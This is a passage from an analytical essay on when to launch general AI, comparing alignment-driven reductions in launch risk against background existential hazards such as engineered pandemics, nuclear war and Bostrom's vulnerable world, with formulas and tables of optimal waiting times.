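This result depends on the laboratory always having more to gain from greater capability. If C could not exceed 3, ten units of safety work would raise the chance of survival to 74 percent, and thirty units to 90 percent. Something similar happened in aviation. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early safety work probably increased the number of crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying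 more recklessly.

*Notes on risk compensation* concludes that people usually offset only part of an improvement in safety, partly because they take time to change their behaviour. A commenter added that risk compensation requires developers who are holding back out of concern for safety. A company already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to safety research, so the research makes its systems safer. The essay's author agreed that AI developers were showing little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change. More restraint would leave more room for risk compensation, and by late 2026 restraint had grown somewhat, since Anthropic had delayed a training run partly to improve alignment.

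Rivalry between states can produce the same effect. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states that can deploy a new technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In their model, a state that is behind gambles on an unsafe version if it is close to the leader's level and the two are bitter enemies. If their hostility is moderate, it holds back unless it catches up. They also found that making the riskiest technologies safer does less good than expected, or even raises the danger, when the rivals are not yet deploying them.

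Researchers can still share some of their safety methods. They can concentrate on improving the safety of systems that developers will deploy anyway, which leaves less room for compensation than making a far more dangerous system look acceptable. It may also matter who receives the methods. *Information in risky technology races* suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leading developer when the losers of a race could cause the disaster, so that the leader has less reason to neglect safety. It also cautions against relying too heavily on any one model of a race, including its own.

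## How much background risk a delay adds

A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year is a convenient round number, but the best launch date depends on the true rate. In 2022 McAleese tried to estimate that rate by combining the risks from separate dangers, taking most of his figures from Ord's *The Precipice*.

### McAleese's figures

Ord gave AI a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, but he assumed that people would work hard on safety in the meantime. McAleese thought the risk at launch might be 90 percent or higher without any such work. Researchers had done limited safety work by 2022, so he settled on 50 percent for a launch that year. He guessed that alignment research would lower the risk by one percentage point a year, bringing it close to zero in about 50 years.

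He then added up the state risks. Ord's estimates for a century were 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural pandemics added 1 in 10,000, and asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together added the same again. The sum is about 0.3 percent a century, which gives his 0.003 percent a year. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese concluded, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without building up much risk. (A thousand years would add about 3 percent.)

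Transition risks from other new technologies are much larger. Ord estimated the risk over the century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his estimate of 10 percent for AI. McAleese was unsure whether this favored hurrying or delay. He thought hurrying might reduce existential risk overall if the total from these technologies was higher than the risk from AI, or rising, but that delay would be better if the total was fairly low or falling.

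McAleese compares total risks, but the waiting rule depends on yearly rates. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent is about 0.08 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a year of waiting removes one percentage point of launch risk, about twelve times as much. If the other technologies carried a 20 percent risk over the century, twice Ord's figure for AI, his comparison would favour hurrying. But the yearly risk would be only 0.22 percent, so waiting would still be safer. With launch risk at 50 percent, the background risk would have to reach about 2 percent a year, or roughly 87 percent over a century, to cancel the gain from waiting.

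These dangers won't be spread evenly over time, because each depends on when a technology arrives. But even if the whole 8 percent fell within a single decade, the hazard would be about 0.8 percent a year, which is too low to justify hurrying by McAleese's figures. The year-by-year test he applies to state risks would give the same answer. He also accepts that an extra year of delay might be worthwhile even if nobody can slow the other technologies.

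### Later estimates

McAleese's 50 percent estimate is for a launch in 2022 with that year's methods, and Ord's figures are older. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", not precise values. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of critical essays, argues that he gave too little support for even the order of magnitude of his engineered pandemic estimate.

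*The Precipice Revisited* reviewed how the dangers had changed in the roughly four years since Ord's book came out. Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace. Pandemic risk had changed in both directions, since vaccines could be developed faster but AI could help people make biological weapons.

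Changes in nuclear risk have little effect on when to build general AI. Raising Ord's original estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war tenfold would add 0.009 percentage points to the yearly hazard. He rated the risk so low partly because scientists know of no clear way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, though he now expects those arsenals to grow.

The disagreement about engineered pandemics is far wider. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 people, some of them experts on those risks and others superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calculated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. The institute's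 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so their record does not yet show which group to trust.

The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and engineered pathogens a 0.01 percent chance. The experts gave them 0.55 percent and 1 percent. This disagreement affects the best launch date less than its size suggests. The table converts these forecasts into yearly rates and shows the best wait if launch risk is 10 percent today and safety progress runs at 10 percent a year.

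| Basis of the estimate | Background hazard per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, nuclear war and engineered pathogens | 0.001% | 69 years |
| Ord's state risks | 0.003% | 58 years |
| Experts, nuclear war and engineered pathogens | 0.02% | 39 years |
| Ord's state risks and other technologies | 0.083% | 25 years |

Cutting the hazard to a tenth adds only about 23 years to the wait. The 69-year wait assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for seven decades, so it should not be taken literally, but the best wait is long in every row.

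These estimates could understate the background hazard. The tournament figures cover only two causes of extinction and no other existential catastrophes. Century-long forecasts also allow for the chance that general AI arrives partway through and ends the danger, whereas the background hazard covers only the years before a launch. If all of Ord's 8 percent fell in the first fifty years, the yearly hazard would be about 0.17 percent and the best wait would be about 18 years.

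Using forecasts of smaller disasters to estimate the background risk of extinction would make the estimate far too high. The experts in the tournament gave about a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, ten times the chance they gave that one would kill everyone.

### The part that general AI would remove

Only the avoidable background hazard counts against waiting, because any danger that general AI would leave in place threatens humanity whatever the launch date. Suppose that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and that a successful launch would remove 60 percent of it. The other 0.04 points might come from states that keep their nuclear weapons. Humanity's chance of surviving to some distant year T, if it launches after t years, has three parts:

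1. It survives the wait with probability exp(−0.001t).
2. It survives the launch with probability 1 − p(t).
3. It survives the remaining years with probability exp(−0.0004(T − t)).

Multiplying these gives exp(−0.0004T) × exp(−0.0006t) × (1 − p(t)). The first factor is the same for every launch date, so it doesn't affect which date is best. The other two factors are Binder's formula with a hazard of 0.06 percent instead of 0.1 percent. With launch risk and safety progress as before, the stopping risk falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and the best wait rises from 23 years to about 28.

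Protective measures during the wait lower the avoidable hazard further. If vaccines, screening and specialised AI could remove half of those 0.06 points until the launch, the best wait would be about 35 years. Such measures affect the best launch date only if they reduce a danger that general AI would also have removed. A treaty that permanently reduced only the other 0.04 points would make humanity safer before and after the launch, but would not change the best date.

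### The lag before protection

Protection would lag behind the launch, because people would still have to produce vaccines, refit buildings and negotiate over weapons. Covid gives a rough idea of how fast vaccines can be ready. Ord recalls that experts expected one to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year.

If the annual hazard δ is constant, the lag between launch and protection does not affect the best launch date. Suppose the launch is t years from now and protection begins five years later. Humanity must then survive t + 5 years instead of t, which multiplies its chance of success by exp(−5δ), or about 0.995 if δ is 0.1 percent. This reduces the chance by about half a percent, whether the launch is today or in 23 years.

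When the hazard varies from year to year, a one-year delay exposes humanity to the hazard of the year in which protection would otherwise have begun. If developers can launch today and protection takes five years, waiting a year adds exposure to the hazard of the sixth year from now. Humanity faces the hazards of the first five years either way.

Suppose a new pathogen has a 2 percent chance of ending humanity in each of the next three years, after which a vaccine already in development will make it harmless. The total risk is about 6 percent, but AI launched today would not begin to protect people until two years after the danger had passed. The pathogen is a reason to speed up the vaccine and stockpile masks. It has no bearing on when to launch general AI, because only a danger that outlasts the lag between launch and protection can affect that date.

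### Making the wait safer

Making it harder to obtain the materials for a biological weapon is one way to reduce the danger during a wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

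The experts then considered two measures: AI companies would protect their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median forecast dropped to 0.4 percent, which removes almost 90 percent of the added risk. An epidemic on that scale is far from an existential catastrophe, and screening might do little to stop a state with its own laboratories. But neither measure requires general AI, and governments and companies could introduce both during a delay.

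The survey also shows that the background hazard depends on what happens to AI that already exists. A delay in general AI would be more dangerous if current models remained available without safeguards. This added danger is hard to measure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About 5 percent of those who could use language models completed the three main tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

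After seeing this result, forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The completed trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Other defences work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Ord recommends sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of waste water or air, which could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. He also suggests filtering the air in shared buildings and killing germs with ultraviolet light. These methods require little change in people's behaviour, and research on them doesn't help attackers. They would also reduce colds and flu, which would offset part of their cost.

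Specialised AI can contribute to such work without the launch risk of general AI. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and the AI system AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. But Ord warns that faster progress in biology may also create new dangers sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Specialised tools therefore reduce the risk that a delay adds only if they help defenders more than attackers.

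The protection also has to last as long as the delay. Clancy notes that in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann thought secrecy could hold back a dangerous technology for perhaps five years, and that attempts to separate useful from harmful research would fail within ten. Clancy replies that even several years could be valuable if transformative AI is close. That is a good answer for a delay of two or three years but a much weaker one for a delay of 28 years, which would need defences that keep working as the technology spreads, such as clean air.

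### Could anything else remove the largest dangers?

A defender of an early launch can reply that these measures address the easier part of the problem. More than half of Ord's 8 percent comes from dangers other than engineered pandemics. Many of these dangers are unforeseen, and no one can screen orders for a weapon that nobody has imagined. McAleese adds that future technology might allow almost anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing that might take universal surveillance or much better cooperation between countries, and he doubts humanity is competent enough to manage it alone.

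The reply may well be right about unforeseen dangers, but it supports an early launch only if those dangers are large enough each year. Suppose that only general AI would reduce the background hazard, and that it would end it. With Ord's total of 0.083 percent a year, the best wait in the main example is still 25 years. The avoidable hazard would have to be about 1.1 percent a year, roughly thirteen times Ord's total, for an immediate launch to be best.

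Slow safety research would make the reply much stronger. If research lowered launch risk by only 1 percent of its value each year, the hazard needed to justify launching now would be 0.11 percent, slightly above Ord's total. Someone pessimistic about both safety research and humanity's other defences could reasonably favour launching now.

### Wars that humanity survives

Some disasters could make waiting harmful even if they didn't end humanity. McAleese points out that a war between great powers, or even a serious decline in relations, could increase competition over AI and make safety agreements harder to reach. Severe climate change might have a similar effect if it left governments desperate enough to try risky technology.

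Disputes over other matters have already damaged arms control. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) notes that Russia justified suspending its nuclear treaty with the United States by accusing the Americans of seeking its strategic defeat, and that China broke off arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The foundation sees little sign that states can keep nuclear issues separate from their wider rivalry. Such disputes might end an agreement on AI just as easily.

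The calculation should count a breakdown of this kind as an increase in launch risk. Suppose each year brings a 1 percent chance of a lasting breakdown, after which launch risk is 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Each year of waiting then adds about 0.1 percentage points to expected launch risk, as much as the whole background hazard in the main example. This shortens the best wait from 23 years to about 17.

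Nobody knows the chance of such a breakdown. A Lancet commission on threats to health counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. None started a nuclear war, so the count shows that such incidents were common but not how often one would lead to war.

Relations between countries can also improve during a delay. The United States and Russia are now on bad terms, and the United States and China are competing to lead in AI. If this is an unusually hostile period, a launch ten years from now might be safer even if researchers had learned little by then. But a shared scare may not bring countries together. In Ord's account of Covid, the unity of the first few months soon gave way to the old national and political divisions.

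## Whether the spread of dangerous technology calls for earlier AI

Ord's estimates give a background hazard of about 0.08 percent a year if spread evenly over the century. That is too low to justify hurrying if safety research makes steady progress. But this is an average, and the yearly hazard could rise steeply if more and more people gain the means to kill on a huge scale. In that case, a delay that adds little risk today could be very dangerous later.

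The argument for an earlier launch combines four claims:

- The means of mass harm are becoming cheaper and more widely available.
- Defences against them improve more slowly.
- General AI would reverse this trend and would not speed it up.
- Much of the rise in danger will come before safety research has achieved most of its gains.

Someone who accepts every claim except the one about safety research has a reason to want general AI eventually, but no reason to want it soon.

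### How destructive power could spread

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

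Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would only slow the spread of the secret, and no government could collect all the glass and metal in the world. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. The threat of punishment does not deter what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

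He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. Suppose that exactly one in a million does, and that skill and motive are unrelated. If 1,000 people are able to build a weapon, the chance that at least one of them wants to use it is 0.1 percent. With 100,000 able people the chance is 9.5 percent, and with a million it is 63 percent. While the number of able people is small, doubling it roughly doubles the chance, even if nobody becomes more malicious.

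The damage a single attack can do also matters. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a joking version of the trend, modelled on Moore's law about the growth of computing power. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes it: every 18 months, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". Taken literally, the joke implies a growth rate. If IQ scores follow the usual bell curve and the minimum falls from 150 to 140 over fifteen years, the number of people above it grows about ninefold, which means it doubles roughly every five years. (Destroying the world would also take money, materials and practical skill, so this is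 only an illustration.)

The vulnerable world hypothesis supports an early launch less strongly than it may seem to. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, so the hypothesis could be true even if the background hazard of existential catastrophe stayed low. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks the number they could kill may be roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that guess, about one such technology in five would threaten extinction.

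The hypothesis also predicts that a black ball will appear "at some point" if development continues. It gives no yearly rate, so anyone using it to argue about timing has to supply one.

### A hazard that doubles every five years

Suppose the background hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every five years. It reaches 0.4 percent after ten years, 1.6 percent after twenty and 6.4 percent after thirty. As in the main example, launch risk is 10 percent today and safety progress reduces it by 10 percent a year. The rising hazard shortens the best wait from 23 years, the result with a constant hazard, to just under 10 years, so some waiting is still better than launching now.

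If the hazard starts at δ₀ and doubles every d years, humanity's chance of surviving a wait of t years is:

exp(−δ₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1))

Multiplying this by 1 − p(t) gives the overall chance of success, which stops growing when the hazard at time t, δ₀ × 2^(t/d), equals r × p(t) / (1 − p(t)). This is the same test as before, except that the hazard now changes over time.

The best wait stays above zero because the decision to wait a little longer depends only on the hazard during that extra time. At today's rates, a year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about 1.1 percent of its value, while the hazard lowers the chance of surviving until launch by only 0.1 percent. The much higher hazard thirty years from now does not affect this comparison, because humanity can still launch before it arrives. Over time, the hazard grows and each year of research removes less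 risk, until the yearly gain from research equals the yearly loss from the hazard shortly before the tenth year.

The table shows how the result changes with the speed of the rise. Launching today gives a 90 percent chance of success in every row.

| Background hazard doubles every | Best wait | Success at the best date | Success after exactly 10 years | Success after exactly 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
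| Never | 23 years | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 years | 14 years | 95.3% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 94.3% | 94.3% | 63% |
| 2 years | 5 years | 92.7% | 88.1% | Almost zero |
| 1 year | 3 years | 91.7% | 22% | Almost zero |

The bottom rows are not forecasts, since no hazard could keep doubling every year for three decades, but even in those rows the best plan is to wait three years. Launching immediately would be best only if the hazard were already about 1.1 percent, however fast it was rising. So people who think the danger is low today but rising steeply have a reason to launch sooner than they otherwise would, but not yet to launch immediately.

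### Lead times and fixed pauses

That conclusion assumes that humanity can launch at whatever moment it chooses and that protection begins immediately. Neither is likely to be true.

A lag between launch and protection makes the best launch date earlier if the hazard is rising, but has no effect on it if the hazard is constant. When the hazard is rising, each year of delay exposes people to a later, more dangerous year. If protection takes five years to take effect, the best wait in the five-year doubling example falls from about 10 years to 7. If it took more than about 17 years, launching today would be best, because a delay now would leave people unprotected at a time when the hazard exceeded 1.1 percent.

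Slow construction has a similar effect. Suppose developers need fifteen years to build general AI. If they start today, they launch it five years after the best date, with a 93 percent chance of success. If they start five years from now, the chance falls to 88.5 percent. The work would therefore be urgent, even though launching the system today, if that were possible, would be a mistake.

Bostrom makes the related argument that some defences have to be in place before anyone knows exactly what they are for. A surveillance system able to stop a lone attacker would take many years to build, but the warning before an attack might be hours or days. For example, a laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. General AI could be one of these defences. But the chance of a sudden discovery is part of each year's background hazard,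 so a forecaster who has counted it there should not count it again as a separate reason to hurry.

A fixed-length pause can also restore the urgency. In the five-year doubling example, a ten-year pause gives a 94 percent chance of success and a thirty-year pause gives 63 percent. The longest pause that is no worse than launching today lasts just under 19 years. Suppose governments expect a constant hazard and bind themselves to a 23-year pause, which would be best if they were right. If the hazard instead doubles every five years, humanity's chance of success drops to about 84 percent, lower than if nobody had paused.

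Most of that loss comes from being unable to end the pause early. Governments that reviewed the pause every two or three years could end it when the danger rose, provided they noticed in time and developers could finish the work quickly. A steeply rising hazard is therefore a better argument against long, rigid pauses than against waiting at all.

### When another technology arrives first

Some dangers may come all at once, when a particular technology becomes available. This is the argument for McAleese's reordering strategy, in which superintelligence comes first and humanity faces one dangerous transition instead of several.

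Suppose that the background hazard is a constant 0.1 percent, and that in year 20 a new technology will add a one-off 3 percent risk of existential catastrophe, which general AI would prevent if humanity had launched it by then. Delaying the launch exposes humanity to this extra risk only if the delay lasts past year 20.

In the main example, humanity would otherwise wait 23 years. With the new technology, waiting that long means facing the 3 percent risk, which cuts the chance of success from 96.7 percent to 93.8 percent. Launching just before year 20 avoids that risk and keeps the chance of success at almost exactly 96.7 percent, because the last three years of research would have added very little. The new technology is a good reason to launch three years earlier, but launching today would give only a 90 percent chance of success.

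There is less reason to launch AI before the other technology if that technology will arrive very soon. Suppose it is due in two years instead of twenty. Launching AI just before it arrives gives a 91.6 percent chance of success, because launch risk is still above 8 percent. Accepting the other technology's one-off 3 percent risk and waiting the full 23 years gives 93.8 percent. On these figures, launching AI first is worthwhile only if the other technology is at least six years away. If it is two years away, its one-off risk would have to exceed about 5 percent to justify launching AI first.

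The same reasoning applies to all the other technologies together. Ignoring other background hazards, suppose humanity had to face all of Ord's 8 percent risk before launching general AI. Waiting would still be safer than launching today if research had meanwhile reduced launch risk from 10 percent to below about 2.2 percent. At the assumed rate of progress, that reduction would take around fifteen years.

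### Would general AI reverse the spread?

General AI might help to stop a lone attacker, but Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world relies on other remedies. He argues that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within countries and strong cooperation between them. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

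Bostrom thinks states could already contain a considerable share of the threats from individuals if they made full use of existing technology. Such a system would need specialised AI but not general AI. Its great drawback is that a despot could use it to suppress all opposition, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. General AI does not obviously avoid this problem. To stop the one person in a million who would attack, an AI system would have to watch almost everyone or make the attacks harmless, for instance with better vaccines and cleaner air.

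General AI also might not reduce the number of people able to cause mass harm. Dickens guessed that AI controlled by many people would make biological weapons easier to build. McAleese describes a worse possibility, in which computers become so powerful and cheap that anyone can create a superintelligence at home. AI itself would then be a black ball. According to *Superintelligence 27*, better hardware gives more of a chance to small projects, which are less likely to care about safety. The race among leading developers can be dangerous too. Bostrom notes that a developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks.

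Yudkowsky (2008) warned in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that people easily believe they understand AI better than they do. The warning applies to both optimists and pessimists, but it matters especially for a plan that depends on launching a poorly understood system to control better understood dangers.

If many people still had destructive technology after general AI was launched, the launch would remove only part of the background hazard. If it removed half, the avoidable hazard in the five-year doubling example would start at 0.05 percent, and the best waiting time would rise from about 10 years to about 13.

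### What studies of AI and biology can show

Existing AI systems may be adding to the spread of dangerous technology, and researchers have examined this most directly in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert forecast a 0.3 percent chance of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

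That is a fourfold increase, or two doublings. If the whole background hazard rose in the same proportion, from 0.1 percent to about 0.42 percent, and stayed there, the best wait in the main example would fall from 23 years to 9. The experts forecast only 0.4 percent if models were protected and screening of DNA orders was compulsory. Applying that smaller increase to the background hazard gives a wait of about 20 years.

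These conversions probably exaggerate AI's effect on the timing. The survey asked about large outbreaks, and an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is tens of thousands of times smaller than one that kills everybody. Help for novices may raise the chance of the smaller disaster far more than the chance of extinction. Extinction would probably require an exceptionally capable attacker, who may also gain less from a chatbot.

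The experts were also judging a hypothetical capability. Hong and colleagues tested a real one in their randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Only about four people with language models and five without them completed the main tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have detected a fivefold improvement but might well have missed a modest one. It measured what novices could do in a laboratory, so it doesn't directly estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

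Another important quantity is how long the best open models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models that companies keep under their own control. A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts on a model it controls, but it can do little to stop people from removing the safeguards on an open model they have downloaded. The lag is roughly how long society has after a dangerous capability is first seen before anyone can use it. Even if the lag were measured exactly, the risk of extinction would remain uncertain, because it also depends on who wants to cause harm and what they need besides the model.

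### Whether slowing AI would slow the spread

If AI is helping to spread dangerous skills, delaying AI may also slow the growth of the background hazard. The simple model leaves out this effect because the hazard in it grows at the same rate whatever developers do.

Suppose that without AI progress the hazard would double every ten years instead of every five. A general slowdown would then lengthen the best wait from about 10 years to 14 and raise the chance of success from 94.3 percent to 95.3 percent. It would also make mistakes in timing less harmful. A thirty-year pause would have about a 90 percent chance of success instead of 63 percent, which is almost the same as launching today. People who blame AI for most of the growing danger therefore have the weakest reason to want general AI sooner, unless they think a slowdown would come too late.

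It may be too late to stop some dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied, and users may keep finding new uses for it for years. Halting AI development today would prevent new models from adding to the danger, but it would leave the existing ones in circulation. Other technologies, such as cheaper DNA synthesis, could also continue to spread.

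It also matters who slows down. If every developer is delayed by a year, open models reach a dangerous level a year later. But if only the leading companies slow down, the developers of open models can close the gap, which leaves society less time between seeing a new danger in a controlled system and facing it everywhere. A slowdown by the leading companies is still useful if open developers depend on copying them, but less so if open developers can make the same advances on their own.

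Defences can spread as well. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare. Software companies might use it to fix weaknesses in their programs, and governments might use it to introduce DNA screening or stockpile masks. The buffer is useful only if people act during it, and while a company can fix a program in days, refitting a country's buildings with better air filters would take years.

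If defences eventually catch up, the hazard may rise for a time and then fall. Suppose that it doubles every five years for a decade, reaching 0.4 percent, and then halves every five years. Launching in year 10 gives a 94.3 percent chance of success, while launching in year 40 gives 94.9 percent. Waiting is slightly better because the hazard soon falls and research continues to reduce launch risk. Whether rising danger supports an early launch therefore depends partly on how long the rise will last.

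### Slowing some technologies and not others

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Following it could change the order in which technologies arrive without hurrying AI. The principle can be useful even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can. Ideally, a defence arrives before the weapon it protects against. If the weapon must come first, shortening the wait for the defence still leaves less time for a disaster to happen.

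He gives several examples. Researchers could avoid work on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear weapons easier to produce while making nuclear power only slightly cheaper. A few closely supervised companies could supply DNA as a service, so customers would not own the machines that make it. Funders could favour disease monitoring and air filtration. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* discusses a broader version of this idea by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which gives priority to any intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it.

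A common objection is that if one scientist declines to develop something dangerous, another will do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work did not make a discovery happen any sooner would be wasting their time. If the work does make it happen sooner, declining to do it delays the danger. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology carried a significant risk every month until defences were ready.

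The gain from delaying a dangerous technology can be large compared with the gain from hurrying AI. In the example where a technology will bring a 3 percent risk in two years, the best available plan gave humanity a 93.8 percent chance of success. If governments could delay that technology until year 10, general AI could arrive just before it, after almost ten years of safety research, and the chance would rise to 95.4 percent.

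This strategy has two serious limits. First, it requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom admits that it would make no sense if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise. It can therefore do little about the unforeseen dangers that make up a large part of Ord's estimate. Second, it only delays the danger. If attackers will always have the advantage in some field, people will still need another way to control the problem after slowing that field.

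## Counting extinction or counting the deaths of people now alive

The background hazard is a danger to humanity as a whole, so a year in which 62 million people die of disease, accidents and old age counts as safe if humanity survives. But someone alive today may care more about their own chance of dying from any cause. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which he converts into a 2.5 percent chance of death each year. That is 25 times the background hazard of 0.1 percent in the main example. The higher rate fits the person-affecting view and the lower one fits the impersonal view, and they lead to very different launch dates.

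### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. The break-even risk of about 97 percent comes from weighing 1,400 years of life against 40. He gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. For life after a successful launch, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. If medicine kept everyone at that rate for good, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

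The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI would end ageing. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

When a critic objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows such a risk is acceptable. The model shows only that average life expectancy would be higher than if nobody ever launched superintelligence. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, but few people would trade a normal life for it. Bostrom also warns in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

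### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom's second model lets the launch date vary. It calls the yearly chance of death m0 before the launch (1/40) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400). For each person still alive, waiting another year has three effects:

- It adds a year of ordinary life.
- It adds r × p × 1,400 years, because research makes the launch safer.
- It removes m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400 years, because some people die before a launch that would have saved them.

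The best date comes when the two gains equal the loss. Solving for p gives the stopping risk, and the wait follows from it:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

This is almost Binder's formula with m0 in place of δ. The small subtraction of m1 accounts for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait.

If safety progress is 10 percent a year, the stopping risk is about 19 percent when the deaths of people now alive count, compared with 1 percent when only extinction counts. If launch risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is about 9 years instead of 39. If launch risk is already as low as 10 percent, an immediate launch is best for people alive today, although waiting 23 years is best for humanity.

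The table shows what each date means by both measures, starting from a launch risk of 50 percent.

| Launch date | Humanity's chance of success | Average years left for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 |
| In 9 years | 80% | 899 |
| In 39 years | 95% | 545 |

Waiting 39 years instead of 9 to launch general AI gives humanity a much better chance of avoiding extinction, but people alive today would lose about 350 years of life on average. More than 60 percent of them would die before the launch.

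The two measures differ most when safety research is slow. If it cuts launch risk by only 1 percent a year, the stopping risk for people alive today is 69 percent, so they should launch immediately from 50 percent. Humanity should wait about 170 years. (Bostrom's table of waiting times contains an error at this rate of progress. For a starting risk of 95 percent it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

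A commenter worried that following the model would postpone the launch forever, because each year's population could repeat the calculation and decide to wait again. That would not happen as long as research kept making progress, because a year later the launch risk would be lower and the calculated wait would be one year shorter.

The constant death rate is a more serious weakness. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent of the world's population each year, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in his model. Real death rates are low for most people now and will rise as they age, so the model overstates how many would die during a short wait. With a constant rate of 0.76 percent, the stopping risk would be about 6 percent and the best wait starting from 50 percent would be about 21 years. If ageing is taken into account, the best wait is between 9 and 21 years.

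### What later years are worth

So far every year of life has counted equally. Bostrom then changes this in three ways, adding each change to the ones before.

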